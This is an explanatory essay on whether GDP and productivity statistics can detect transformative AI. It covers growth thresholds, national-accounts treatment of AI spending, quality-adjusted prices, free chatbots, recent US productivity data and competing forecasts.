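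### Slow growth after full automation, and fast growth without it

When Trammell published the two-good example, he nonetheless thought it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10 per cent a year, the rate at which the East Asian economies grew while catching up. He said he would be surprised if new goods alone cancelled out the effect of automation, and noted that they could also add to it.

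His 2026 essay gives odds. He puts about one chance in three on something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently limiting output before growth has risen more than tenfold. Otherwise he expects full automation, with growth limited mainly by how fast machines can copy themselves. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so his central guess for peak growth is about a million to ten million times today's rate. He is extremely unsure of this, and leaves one chance in four that growth would peak at no more than ten times today's rate. Altogether, the chance that growth never rises more than tenfold is

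1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2.

Trammell has done more than any other economist to question growth as a measure of transformative AI, but he gives even odds that growth will reach ten times today's rate. That is about 30 per cent a year, which would pass Davidson's threshold.

The objection is serious if crossing a growth threshold is supposed to be necessary for transformative AI. On Trammell's numbers, a fully automated economy has a one-in-four chance of never growing much faster than 30 per cent, though that probability also covers causes of slow growth other than new goods. Slow growth is therefore evidence against full automation, but doesn't rule it out.

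The forecaster can check spending figures to see whether new goods are the reason measured growth is slow. By year 14 of the two-good example, people spend more than 98 per cent of their income on something that didn't exist when automation began. If production of old goods is growing 100 per cent a year, total growth can stay below 15 per cent only if those goods have fallen below 15 per cent of spending. So if most spending still goes on familiar kinds of housing, food and transport, new goods can't be keeping measured growth low during a boom. Official spending categories are so broad that a wholly new kind of drug would still count as medicine, so the forecaster would have to look at the goods within each category.

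A threshold has the opposite problem as a sufficient condition, because measured output can grow quickly when little has changed. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* describes a gadget that takes a tenth of spending while its sales grow 50 per cent a year for ten years. It adds 5 percentage points to growth each year, and then another gadget replaces it. After ten gadgets, measured output is 132 times as high, although people have only gone from 100 kinds of optional purchase to 110 and necessities are no easier to afford. In another example from the essay, a single product goes in and out of fashion. People start buying more of it when it takes a tenth of spending and less when it takes a hundredth, so measured output rises 9.5 per cent over a full cycle, even though every quantity returns to its starting level.

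Effects like these could distort decades of growth at ordinary rates, but they are much less likely to push an economy's growth past 30 per cent a year. A gadget with a tenth of spending would have to quadruple its unit sales every year to do that alone. After ten years, people would be buying about a million times as many, and the price would have to fall almost as far to keep the gadget's share of spending steady. If growth did pass 30 per cent, people would almost certainly be getting far more of things they were paying for at the time. A forecaster would still have to look at which goods' sales were growing to find out whether AI had transformed the whole economy or just made one popular product very cheap.

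## AI in the US national accounts: prices, quality and free services

Trammell's examples assume that statisticians measure every price and quantity correctly, but they are a long way from doing so for AI. The US accounts, which BEA compiles, have no separate line for AI, so spending on it falls into broader categories such as computers, software, research and cloud services. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that BEA's detailed product tables list three kinds of circular saw blade but no product that consists only of AI.

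This makes it hard to tell how much of today's growth comes from AI. It would also affect a growth threshold, because even if AI improved enormously, measured growth would depend on who bought it, where its chips came from and how statisticians adjusted its price for quality.

### Where AI spending goes in the accounts

BEA adds up what final buyers spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports.

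*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the cost of installing a rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for the rack itself, and most of the rest pays for the building, power supply and cooling. Renting a rack from a cloud company costs at least $6.6 million a year.

| Transaction | Entry in the accounts | Direct change in US GDP |
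|---|---|---|
| A US company imports the rack for $3m and pays US firms $1.5m to house it | Investment +$4.5m, imports −$3m | +$1.5m |
| An AI company rents the rack for a year to train a model | Investment in research +$6.6m | +$6.6m |
| A foreign firm rents it instead | Exports +$6.6m | +$6.6m |
| A US bank rents it instead | Intermediate input | None |
| A household pays $20 a month for a chatbot | Consumption +$240 a year | +$240 |
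| A household uses a free chatbot | No entry | None |

The investment figure already includes the $3 million for the imported rack, and statisticians subtract it because nobody in the United States produced the rack. If the company cancelled the order, both entries would disappear and GDP would be the same, so the subtraction doesn't mean that imports reduce output. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth, but that figure doesn't include what the same equipment added to investment.

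The bank's case matters most for the long run, because firms could become AI's biggest customers. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a software firm that pays $25 for an AI code generator and sells the finished program for $100. The AI provider contributes $25 to GDP and the software firm $75, for a total of $100. Without the AI, the firm would have contributed all $100 itself. GDP rises only if the code generator helps the firm sell more programs or better ones.

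AI can lower recorded investment. When a company writes software for its own use, there is no sale price, so statisticians value the software mainly by what it cost to make. Suppose a phone company spends $100 writing a customer-service program, then uses AI to write the next one for $20. Recorded investment drops by $80. Real investment holds steady only if the price index for in-house software also falls by 80 per cent. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) describes the same problem with AI-made films, music and designs, which may cost almost nothing to produce.

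### How much AI investment has added to growth

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists choose categories that contain most AI spending and calculate how much these added to growth. A category's contribution is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its real growth rate. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve Board economists, combines software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the note's figures for two quarters. Carpinelli and her co-authors at the Bank of Italy used a similar method for the first three quarters of 2025.

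| Quarter | Points added to annualised growth, before imports | After imports | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | Over 1 | Almost 0.3 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025 Q2 | Over 0.6 | 0.6 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025 Q3 | Over 0.2 | 0.2 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.75 | 0.14 | Soto and colleagues |
| 2026 Q1 | 1.18 | 0.73 | Soto and colleagues |

After subtracting imports, AI investment added an average of about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025. The figure for early 2026 is higher but less certain, and Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* puts the Fed economists' net estimate at 0.63 points. All these figures include some ordinary office computers and software, which raises them. If statisticians mistake some AI servers for intermediate inputs, that would lower them.

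Other estimates at the time were much larger or much smaller. Gizmodo reports that the economist Jason Furman attributed 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025 to information-processing equipment and software, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year. Furman's figure does not subtract imports. It is also high partly because growth was slow. Annualised growth averaged only about 1.6 per cent in those two quarters, so a contribution of 1.5 percentage points would account for nearly all of it, but for a much smaller share of growth in a boom.

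Imports also explain much of the disagreement about 2026. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026) puts technology's share of growth over the year to the second quarter at 50 per cent with a broad definition, 44 per cent with a narrower one, and 36 per cent after subtracting net imports. In the third quarter, AI-related investment and imports were about equal, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), so they roughly cancelled out.

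EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives the press figure of 1.39 percentage points over the four quarters to September 2026 and credits it to Business Today. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, puts it at about 1.3 points in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Both figures are probably gross, because they are far above every net estimate in the table and close to the largest gross ones.

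Quarterly growth estimates are also unstable. In October, Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, discussed third-quarter growth of 3.4 per cent. A month later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put it at 4.3 per cent. That revision of 0.9 percentage points is larger than AI's net contribution in any quarter in the table.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies install 1,000 racks this year and 1,000 next year, the racks add the same amount to output in both years, so they add nothing to growth in the second. For AI to keep output growing at 15 or 30 per cent a year, data centres would have to raise production elsewhere, or companies would have to build many more of them every year.

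Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment did, because a rack in full use earns back its cost in about a year. But they assume most of these services go to final users. Knightley reports that only 2 to 3 per cent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. With about 130 million households, that comes to at most $1.4 billion a year, or 0.005 per cent of GDP. Exports and the training of new models could make up some of the difference between household spending and the expected addition to GDP, but most sales to ordinary firms would not count directly towards GDP.

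### Adjusting prices for quality

If a household pays $20 a month for a chatbot this year and next, its spending stays the same, but its real consumption rises if the chatbot gets better. Statisticians account for the improvement through the deflator. If they judge that $20 now buys twice as much, they record a price fall of 50 per cent, and real consumption doubles.

The simplest way to separate price from quality is the matched-model method, which compares the prices of identical products over time. If an AI model costs $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) in January and $5 in December, its price has halved. The method works badly when companies tend to replace old models rather than cut their prices. Suppose a model stays at $10 until its maker withdraws it, and an equally good one arrives at $1. Customers now pay a tenth as much, but a matched-model index shows no fall because neither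 model changed price.

Hedonic regression gets around this by putting a price on features. Statisticians collect the prices and features of many products and fit an equation such as

ln(price) = a + b × test score + d × (1 if this year, 0 if last year).

The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a higher score, and d measures how much prices changed at any given score. Suppose that last year a model scoring 50 cost $1 and every 10 extra points doubled the price. A model scoring 70 would have cost $4. If one goes on sale this year for $2, its quality-adjusted price has halved, even though $2 is more than last year's model cost. The estimate is accurate only if the listed features capture what customers want, and a test score may be a poor guide to that.

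Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, used a form of matching in which they sorted models into tiers by ability and tracked the cheapest model in each tier from month to month. The price per token fell about 35-fold a year. But answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a given piece of work fell about 16-fold, or 94 per cent. Epoch AI similarly estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Statistical agencies rarely record price falls this steep, and Korinek and McKelvey note that even falls of 20 to 30 per cent a year count as outliers.

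The choice of deflator makes an enormous difference to growth in AI services. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, US revenue from these services rose from $68 billion in 2024 to $164 billion in 2025, or 2.4 times. If prices fell 25 per cent, real output grew

2.42 ÷ 0.75 = 3.2 times, or about 220 per cent.

If prices fell 13-fold, it grew

2.42 × 13 = 31.5 times, or about 3,050 per cent.

The effect on GDP is much smaller, because chain-weighting multiplies each product's growth by its share of final spending. If that share is s, a 13-fold price fall over the year multiplies measured GDP by 13^s, while a 25 per cent fall multiplies it by (1/0.75)^s.

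| AI services' share of final spending | Points added to GDP growth if prices fall 25% | If prices fall 13-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (about what households pay now) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 13.7 |

The choice of deflator for AI has little effect on measured growth at today's level of household spending on AI. If AI made up 5 per cent of final spending, that choice could determine whether measured growth crossed a 15 per cent threshold. With the faster price fall, measured growth would be almost 14 per cent even if people bought no more of anything else.

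The table assumes that statisticians update the spending shares continuously. If they compared only whole years, using the Fisher index from BEA's example of apples and oranges, a 1 per cent share would add 6.3 points instead of 2.6.

Better price indices would raise measured GDP less when it is firms that buy the AI. If statisticians decided that a bank was getting 13 times as much AI for its money, they would raise the AI company's real output and the bank's real inputs by the same amount, leaving GDP unchanged. GDP would rise only if the bank's own services improved and statisticians measured the improvement. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvement in AI reached final output, real US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound, and the true figure is probably much lower, since most firms still make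 little use of AI.

They also estimate what they call AI GDP, the output of the AI sector minus the electricity and labour it takes from the rest of the economy. In 2025 it was about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. At 2023 prices it was $31 trillion, more than US GDP in 2023. The $31 trillion figure is more useful as a measure of how fast AI's capacity is growing. Like Riedel's transistors valued at their 1949 price, it is a poor guide to how much richer people became.

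Economists have worried before that GDP was missing a digital revolution. Korinek and McKelvey accept earlier findings that measurement errors were real but too small to explain slow productivity growth in the internet era. They expect AI to differ because it could replace workers, while better computers still needed people to use them. Firms might then compare the price of AI with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI. If AI's price stopped falling as a result, fast growth in its capacity would produce fast growth in revenue, and could appear in GDP quite suddenly.

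The prices of AI's physical inputs have recently risen. Computer prices had been falling, but Baker reports that they rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. After a year of increases at that rate, a company that spends 13 per cent more on servers than it did a year earlier gets no more computing equipment, so its real investment hasn't grown.

### Valuing free chatbots

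As of May 2025, ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users and 15.5 million paying subscribers, according to Coyle and Poquiz. More than nine in ten users therefore paid nothing, and their use of ChatGPT added nothing to recorded consumption. The data centres that served them still counted as investment, and any effect on their paid work would appear in their employers' output. But GDP leaves out what people gained from free help with homework, recipes or medical questions.

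One could value the free version of a chatbot at the price of the paid version. At $20 a month, use by 384 million free users would be worth $92 billion a year, about 0.08 per cent of world output. This is probably too high, because most of these people could have paid $20 and chose not to. One could instead use the company's cost of serving them, but then the measured value would fall whenever the chatbot became cheaper to run.

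Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a measure called GDP-B, which adds the benefits of new and free goods to conventional GDP. It estimates these benefits through choice experiments, in which researchers offer each person a different amount of money to go without a service for a set time, and the person accepts or declines. To encourage honest answers, the researchers can carry out some of the deals and pay people who stop using the service.

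Suppose a quarter of users would give up chatbots for a month for $5, half for $20, and four-fifths for $60. The median user then values a month's access at $20. The average is usually higher, because a few people would want much more. If the average were $30 and the United States had 100 million free users, the total would be $36 billion a year, or about 0.12 per cent of GDP. Adding that to GDP would raise growth by 0.12 percentage points in the year chatbots appeared. After that, it would affect growth only if the value kept changing.

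The method has several weaknesses. Someone who loses one chatbot can switch to another, so valuing each chatbot separately and adding up the results gives a much lower total than asking about all chatbots at once. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a rich person may ask for more money than a poor person who uses the service just as much.

A deeper objection is that GDP also leaves out the same kind of benefit for paid goods, such as water. A measure that included the full benefit of chatbots but only what people pay for water would overstate chatbots' share of people's welfare. It would also be hard to compare with past figures, since nobody ran such experiments when radio or penicillin was new.

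Free AI services are unlikely to produce unrecorded growth on the scale of the proposed thresholds. Fifteen per cent of US GDP is about $4.5 trillion, or roughly $35,000 per household. For unrecorded benefits to equal 15 per cent growth, the average household would have to value its free AI at $35,000 a year more than it did the year before. At ordinary growth rates, an extra tenth of a percentage point is worth having, so free services can still matter a great deal for welfare.

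### What statistical agencies are changing

Coyle and Poquiz explain that the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics, lists AI as a distinct type of software and recommends treating data as an asset. Statisticians would value the data by summing the costs of producing it and adding a mark-up for firms that expect to profit from it. Coyle and Poquiz think this is practical but flawed, because the same data can become more valuable when somebody builds a better model.

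Counting data as an asset turns some spending into investment, which raises the level of GDP. It should have much less effect on growth, because agencies normally revise earlier years too. If investment in data were 2 per cent of GDP and grew 10 per cent a year while everything else grew 2 per cent, including it would raise growth from 2 to 2.16 per cent. Countries also adopt such changes slowly. Korinek and McKelvey note that treating research as investment was proposed decades before it was put into practice.

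BEA is working on a faster solution, a separate set of figures for AI. *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes how the agency already produces separate figures for activities that cut across industries, such as tourism and outdoor recreation. It identifies the relevant products, estimates what share of each belongs to the activity, and traces which industries produced them. These "satellite accounts" use the same methods as GDP but do not change the headline figure. BEA's director promised in June that the agency would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026).

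Such figures would cover the production of AI, including data centres, algorithms and energy, but not what a hospital or a bank achieved with it. Brookings proposes filling this gap with an index that combines business surveys with usage data from AI companies to track how intensively each industry and region uses generative AI. Coyle and Poquiz compare the problem to the arrival of steam power. Tables of inputs and outputs would have shown Britain buying more steam engines and making more cotton, but tracking the rise of the factory system would have required counting factories and their workers.

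## US productivity since 2022: how long growth lags behind capability

By late 2026, AI had settled famous open problems in mathematics, yet American productivity was growing at an ordinary pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That equals the average annual growth rate since 1947, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

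Mathematics exaggerates the contrast between AI's capabilities and economic growth, because so few people prove theorems for a living that AI could do all their work with almost no direct effect on GDP. But AI also writes software, answers customers and drafts documents, work that employs millions of people. The free services and quality improvements that GDP misses are too small to hide a boom in all that work, so AI either hasn't reached most of it yet or hasn't raised its output much.

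### Output and productivity in late 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the second quarter's rate. That figure is revised up from 3.4 per cent in BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment, much of it in AI and software. Growth over the four quarters to September averaged about 2.3 per cent, because output barely rose at the end of 2025.

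Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 while hours were almost flat, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). BLS calculated this before BEA revised GDP upward. If all the extra output came from nonfarm businesses and hours are not revised, productivity growth over the year would be about 2.4 per cent instead of 2.1.

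Total factor productivity growth looks weaker. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts it at 0.8 per cent in 2025, down from 1.5 per cent in 2024 and slightly below the average of 0.9 per cent since 1987. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's threshold of three to five times the historical average would be 2.7 to 4.5 per cent on this measure.

Whether output per hour has accelerated depends on the starting year:

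| Period | Average growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2000–07 | 2.7% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% |
| 2020–25 | 1.6% |
| 2022–25 | 2.5% |

How much US productivity growth appears to have accelerated depends mostly on whether the period includes 2020. Output per hour jumped 5.5 per cent that year, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, because businesses laid off less skilled workers in the pandemic, not because of generative AI. Measuring growth from 2020 excludes that jump and removes most of the acceleration. Measuring from 2022 gives the highest recent figure, but productivity had just fallen 1.6 per cent, so some of the later growth was recovery. Even the 2.5 per cent average is below the rate of the early 2000s.

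### Slow adoption and slower growth

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that, in the third quarter, 53 per cent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

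Slow adoption also spreads the gain over more years, so growth may never reach a high threshold. Suppose the economy would grow 2 per cent a year without AI, and that AI has to keep growth at a threshold of 15 per cent while firms are adopting it. If adoption takes five years, AI has to make output 1.8 times what it would otherwise have been by the end. If it takes 20 years, AI has to multiply output by 11, and if it takes 50 years, by about 400.

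Some researchers think general-purpose technologies took roughly fifty years to spread in the twentieth century. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, cited that figure in a discussion with Jason Furman at Harvard in September 2026. 赵 reported the discussion, with a transcript, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. McCrory said firms are adopting AI much faster than that. AI also keeps improving as it spreads, so later adopters gain more.

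### Factories and the electric motor

Firms can also adopt a technology without getting much out of it. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. By 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machines in American factories. Their share reached about half by 1919 and more than three-quarters by 1929. Manufacturing productivity took off only in the 1920s, some 40 years after Pearl Street. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

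In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short. When they switched to electricity, many owners at first replaced only the steam engine, using one big motor and keeping the shafts and belts. They saved some coal, but the factory worked much as before.

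The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and it made no sense to tear down a good factory before it wore out.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot but changes none of its approvals or handovers is like the factory with one big motor. McCrory said that large firms often keep their data behind internal barriers, and that AI may make little difference until they pay to reorganise that data.

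AI will probably take less time to raise productivity growth than the electric motor did. Motors took 17 years to reach 5 per cent of factory power, while 16 per cent of employees used AI daily within four years of ChatGPT's release. Office procedures are also easier to replace than buildings, and AI can do some of the reorganising. But factories, hospitals and power grids will still take years to rebuild.

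### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make measured productivity fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this the productivity J-curve. Ruan (2026) summarises the idea in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, explaining that a general-purpose technology can require large unmeasured investments before any gain appears in the statistics.

If a firm whose staff produce $100 of services a year has 10 per cent of them spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI, sales drop to $90 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls 10 per cent. The staff still produce $100 of output, but statisticians do not record the $10 of new procedures as investment. If everyone returns to ordinary work the next year and the new procedures lift sales to $115, measured productivity rises 28 per cent, although the firm is only 15 per cent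 more productive than when it started.

Furman gave himself as an example. In six months he had written 900,000 lines of code, which he thought would make him more efficient for the rest of his life, but he had produced little else.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated this effect for computers and software. With the unrecorded investment included, total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. The adjustment therefore added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth between those dates, which is large relative to productivity growth of about 1 per cent a year but very small relative to the growth thresholds used to define transformative AI.

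A J-curve could hide explosive growth only if unrecorded investment rose implausibly fast. If output were really growing 15 per cent a year and the official figure were 2 per cent, firms would have to increase unrecorded investment by 13 per cent of GDP in a single year, or about $4 trillion in the United States. The J-curve might explain why measured productivity is growing 2 per cent instead of 3, but a $4 trillion increase in investment would be noticed. The J-curve could also exaggerate growth later, when the benefits of the unrecorded investment arrive all at once.

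### Work that AI does not yet do

McCrory said that in about half of American jobs, people already use Anthropic's Claude models for a quarter of the tasks. Claude did not do all the tasks in any job category, and it was more successful on complex work when people stayed closely involved.

The tasks that AI doesn't do limit how much it can raise output, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI instantly did a quarter of the tasks in a job, and each task had taken the same amount of time. A worker could then finish the job in three-quarters of the time and produce a third more. If this happened in half of all jobs, average output per worker would rise by about 17 per cent, which would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth over ten years. Making AI better at the same tasks wouldn't raise output further, because in this example they already take no time. Output could rise further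 only if AI took over more tasks or firms found new uses for workers' time.

Output can stay flat through years of rapid progress in AI and then rise quickly. Going from automating a quarter of a worker's tasks to automating half raises what the worker can produce by 50 per cent. Going from half to three-quarters doubles it, and automating the last quarter removes the worker as a limit.

### Evidence on AI's effect so far

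Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, asked US workers how much time AI saved them. The reported savings equalled 1.6 per cent of all working hours. From this, Bick and his colleagues calculated that generative AI could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT appeared, or less than half a percentage point a year. This is likely an overestimate, because people may misjudge how much time they save or spend it on something other than work.

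Executives report even smaller effects. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 per cent said AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Their reports of no effect are more credible because executives who have paid for AI have some reason to say that it works.

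Ruan notes that the Danish economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much the same in official records. Workers took up chatbots quickly, but the effects on their earnings and recorded hours were small.

McCrory is more positive, saying that productivity has grown faster in the parts of the economy that use AI heavily. But those industries, especially software, also tended to grow quickly before generative AI, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. Furman put total productivity growth since 2019 at 13 per cent and was unsure whether AI had contributed half a percentage point of that or nothing.

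All of these estimates are consistent with some effect, but none is close to the extra 13 percentage points of annual growth that a 15 per cent threshold would require. Most also describe earlier models, and a 2025 survey can't measure how the agents of late 2026 are affecting output.

### One formula, two forecasts

Forecasts differ as widely as readings of the past. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. They used the same formula:

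gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of their value.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the numbers they put into it:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of these worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
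| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The gap is tenfold because several moderate disagreements multiply together. The largest is over how much of the economy AI can affect. If Acemoglu had used Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposed tasks and kept his own figures for everything else, he would have forecast a gain of 2 per cent.

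Acemoglu's numbers are more out of date. His 23 per cent comes from a study of where computer vision could profitably replace people at the prices of the time. The cost of a given level of AI performance has since fallen many times over. His 27 per cent comes from experiments with early chatbots.

The formula also has a built-in ceiling. If AI could do every task in the economy for nothing, the first three factors would all be 100 per cent and, on Aghion and Bunel's labour share, the gain would be 57 per cent over ten years, or 4.6 per cent a year. The formula is an approximation for small savings. It also leaves out AI that speeds up research or builds more machines, which are the mechanisms that would cause explosive growth, so it can't be used to judge whether such growth is possible. It is still a reasonable way to estimate the effect of AI that helps with part of the work.

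The Anthropic Institute's Jones, Sacher and colleagues applied a similar formula to three scenarios running to 2030. The MIT Stone Center calculates that these scenarios imply productivity gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. These are six-year averages, so growth late in the period could be much faster.

Anthropic has also estimated that today's models, used as people use them now, could raise labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year if the gains spread through the economy over a decade. It had Claude judge how long the tasks in about 100,000 of its conversations would have taken a person without AI, then matched the tasks to occupations and wages and added up the savings.

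Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points isn't directly comparable with the other two, because it also includes the extra investment that usually follows a rise in productivity. With a labour share of 60 per cent, it corresponds to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity, compared with Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. Claude's time estimates may be wrong, and a conversation doesn't show how long the user later spent checking the answer. In January 2026 Anthropic adjusted for tasks that Claude fails at, which cut the estimate to about 1 point.

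Anthropic sells AI to businesses and benefits if they believe a high forecast. Acemoglu helps run the MIT centre that published the comparison, and has argued for years that companies put too much effort into automation. Outsiders can still check the inputs to both forecasts.

Even 1.8 points is small compared with the growth thresholds used to define transformative AI. Added to the CBO's forecast of 1.8 per cent a year, it would raise growth to 3.6 per cent, and output would double in about 20 years instead of 39. That would be a historic improvement in living standards, and it would take years to confirm.

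### Noise and revisions

Quarterly productivity figures vary too much to show a trend. In the third quarter of 2025, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised to 5.2 per cent. The rate fell to 1.6 per cent in the next quarter and 0.8 per cent in the one after. The Productivity Institute, a British research body, put growth over the full year at only 1.9 per cent.

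Statisticians also change the figures after publication, as more complete data come in:

| | Successive estimates (annual rates) |
|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025 Q4 | 1.4%, 0.7%, 0.5%, 0.2% |
| GDP growth, 2026 Q3 | 3.4%, 4.3% |
| Productivity growth, 2026 Q1 | 0.8%, 0.3%, 0.8% |
| Productivity growth, 2026 Q2 | 1.4%, 2.1% |

In March, BEA halved its first estimate of GDP growth for the last quarter of 2025. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) lowered the estimate again in April, and by November it was 0.2 per cent. Productivity growth seemed to collapse in early 2026 when BLS cut its first-quarter figure, as Quartz (2026) reported, but BLS restored the original number two months later.

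President Trump called BEA's first estimate of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026, published just before the midterm elections, "fake" and demanded an investigation. He offered no evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). Between 1999 and 2025, the second estimate differed from the first by an average of 0.5 percentage points, up or down, so this quarter's revision of 0.9 points is large but not bizarre. BEA's third estimate is due on 23 December.

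Revisions can also change the long-run trend. In early 2026, BLS lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. With output unchanged, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. A difference of a third of a percentage point matters a good deal to someone looking for a small AI effect, and a revision of 0.2 points is more than half that size.

### How long past changes took to recognise

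US productivity growth dropped from nearly 3 per cent a year to about 1.5 per cent around 1973. An oil shock and a deep recession came at the same time, so the slowdown looked temporary. The president's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its official estimate of potential output in 1977 and again in 1979, when Edward Denison, the leading specialist in explaining growth, still called the cause of the slowdown a mystery.

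Productivity growth picked up again around 1995, to nearly 3 per cent a year. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, suspected by 1996 that productivity was rising faster than the statistics showed. By 2000 most economists accepted that growth had risen, but Robert Gordon still argued that the lasting improvement was mostly confined to making computers and other durable goods. The boom ended around 2005.

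Such cases are hard to test statistically. A simple test for a break compares average growth before and after a chosen date and divides the difference by its standard error. If growth had not changed, a ratio above about 2 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. But an economist who tries every possible date and keeps the most striking one will find breaks in pure noise. Tests that allow for an unknown date therefore require a ratio of nearly 3, and they need several years of data on each side of the break.

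### Telling 2 per cent from 4, and from 15

Annual US growth had a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points between 1985 and 2024. Suppose a forecaster knows that trend growth used to be 2 per cent, and wants to know whether it has risen by d points. She accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants a 90 per cent chance of noticing a real change. If each year's deviation from trend is independent, she needs about

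((1.64 + 1.28) × 1.7 ÷ d)²

years of data, where 1.64 and 1.28 come from the normal distribution and correspond to her two error rates.

| New trend | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 25 |
| 4% | 7 |
| 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 15% | 1 |

It takes seven years to tell 4 per cent growth from 2 per cent, or roughly 13 if an observer doesn't know when the change began and has to search for the date. One year of 15 per cent growth is enough in either case, because it lies more than seven standard deviations above the old trend.

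Updating odds gives the same answer. Each year of growth at exactly 4 per cent doubles the odds that the trend is 4 per cent rather than 2 per cent. Someone who starts out 10 per cent confident in the higher trend needs seven such years to become more than 90 per cent confident.

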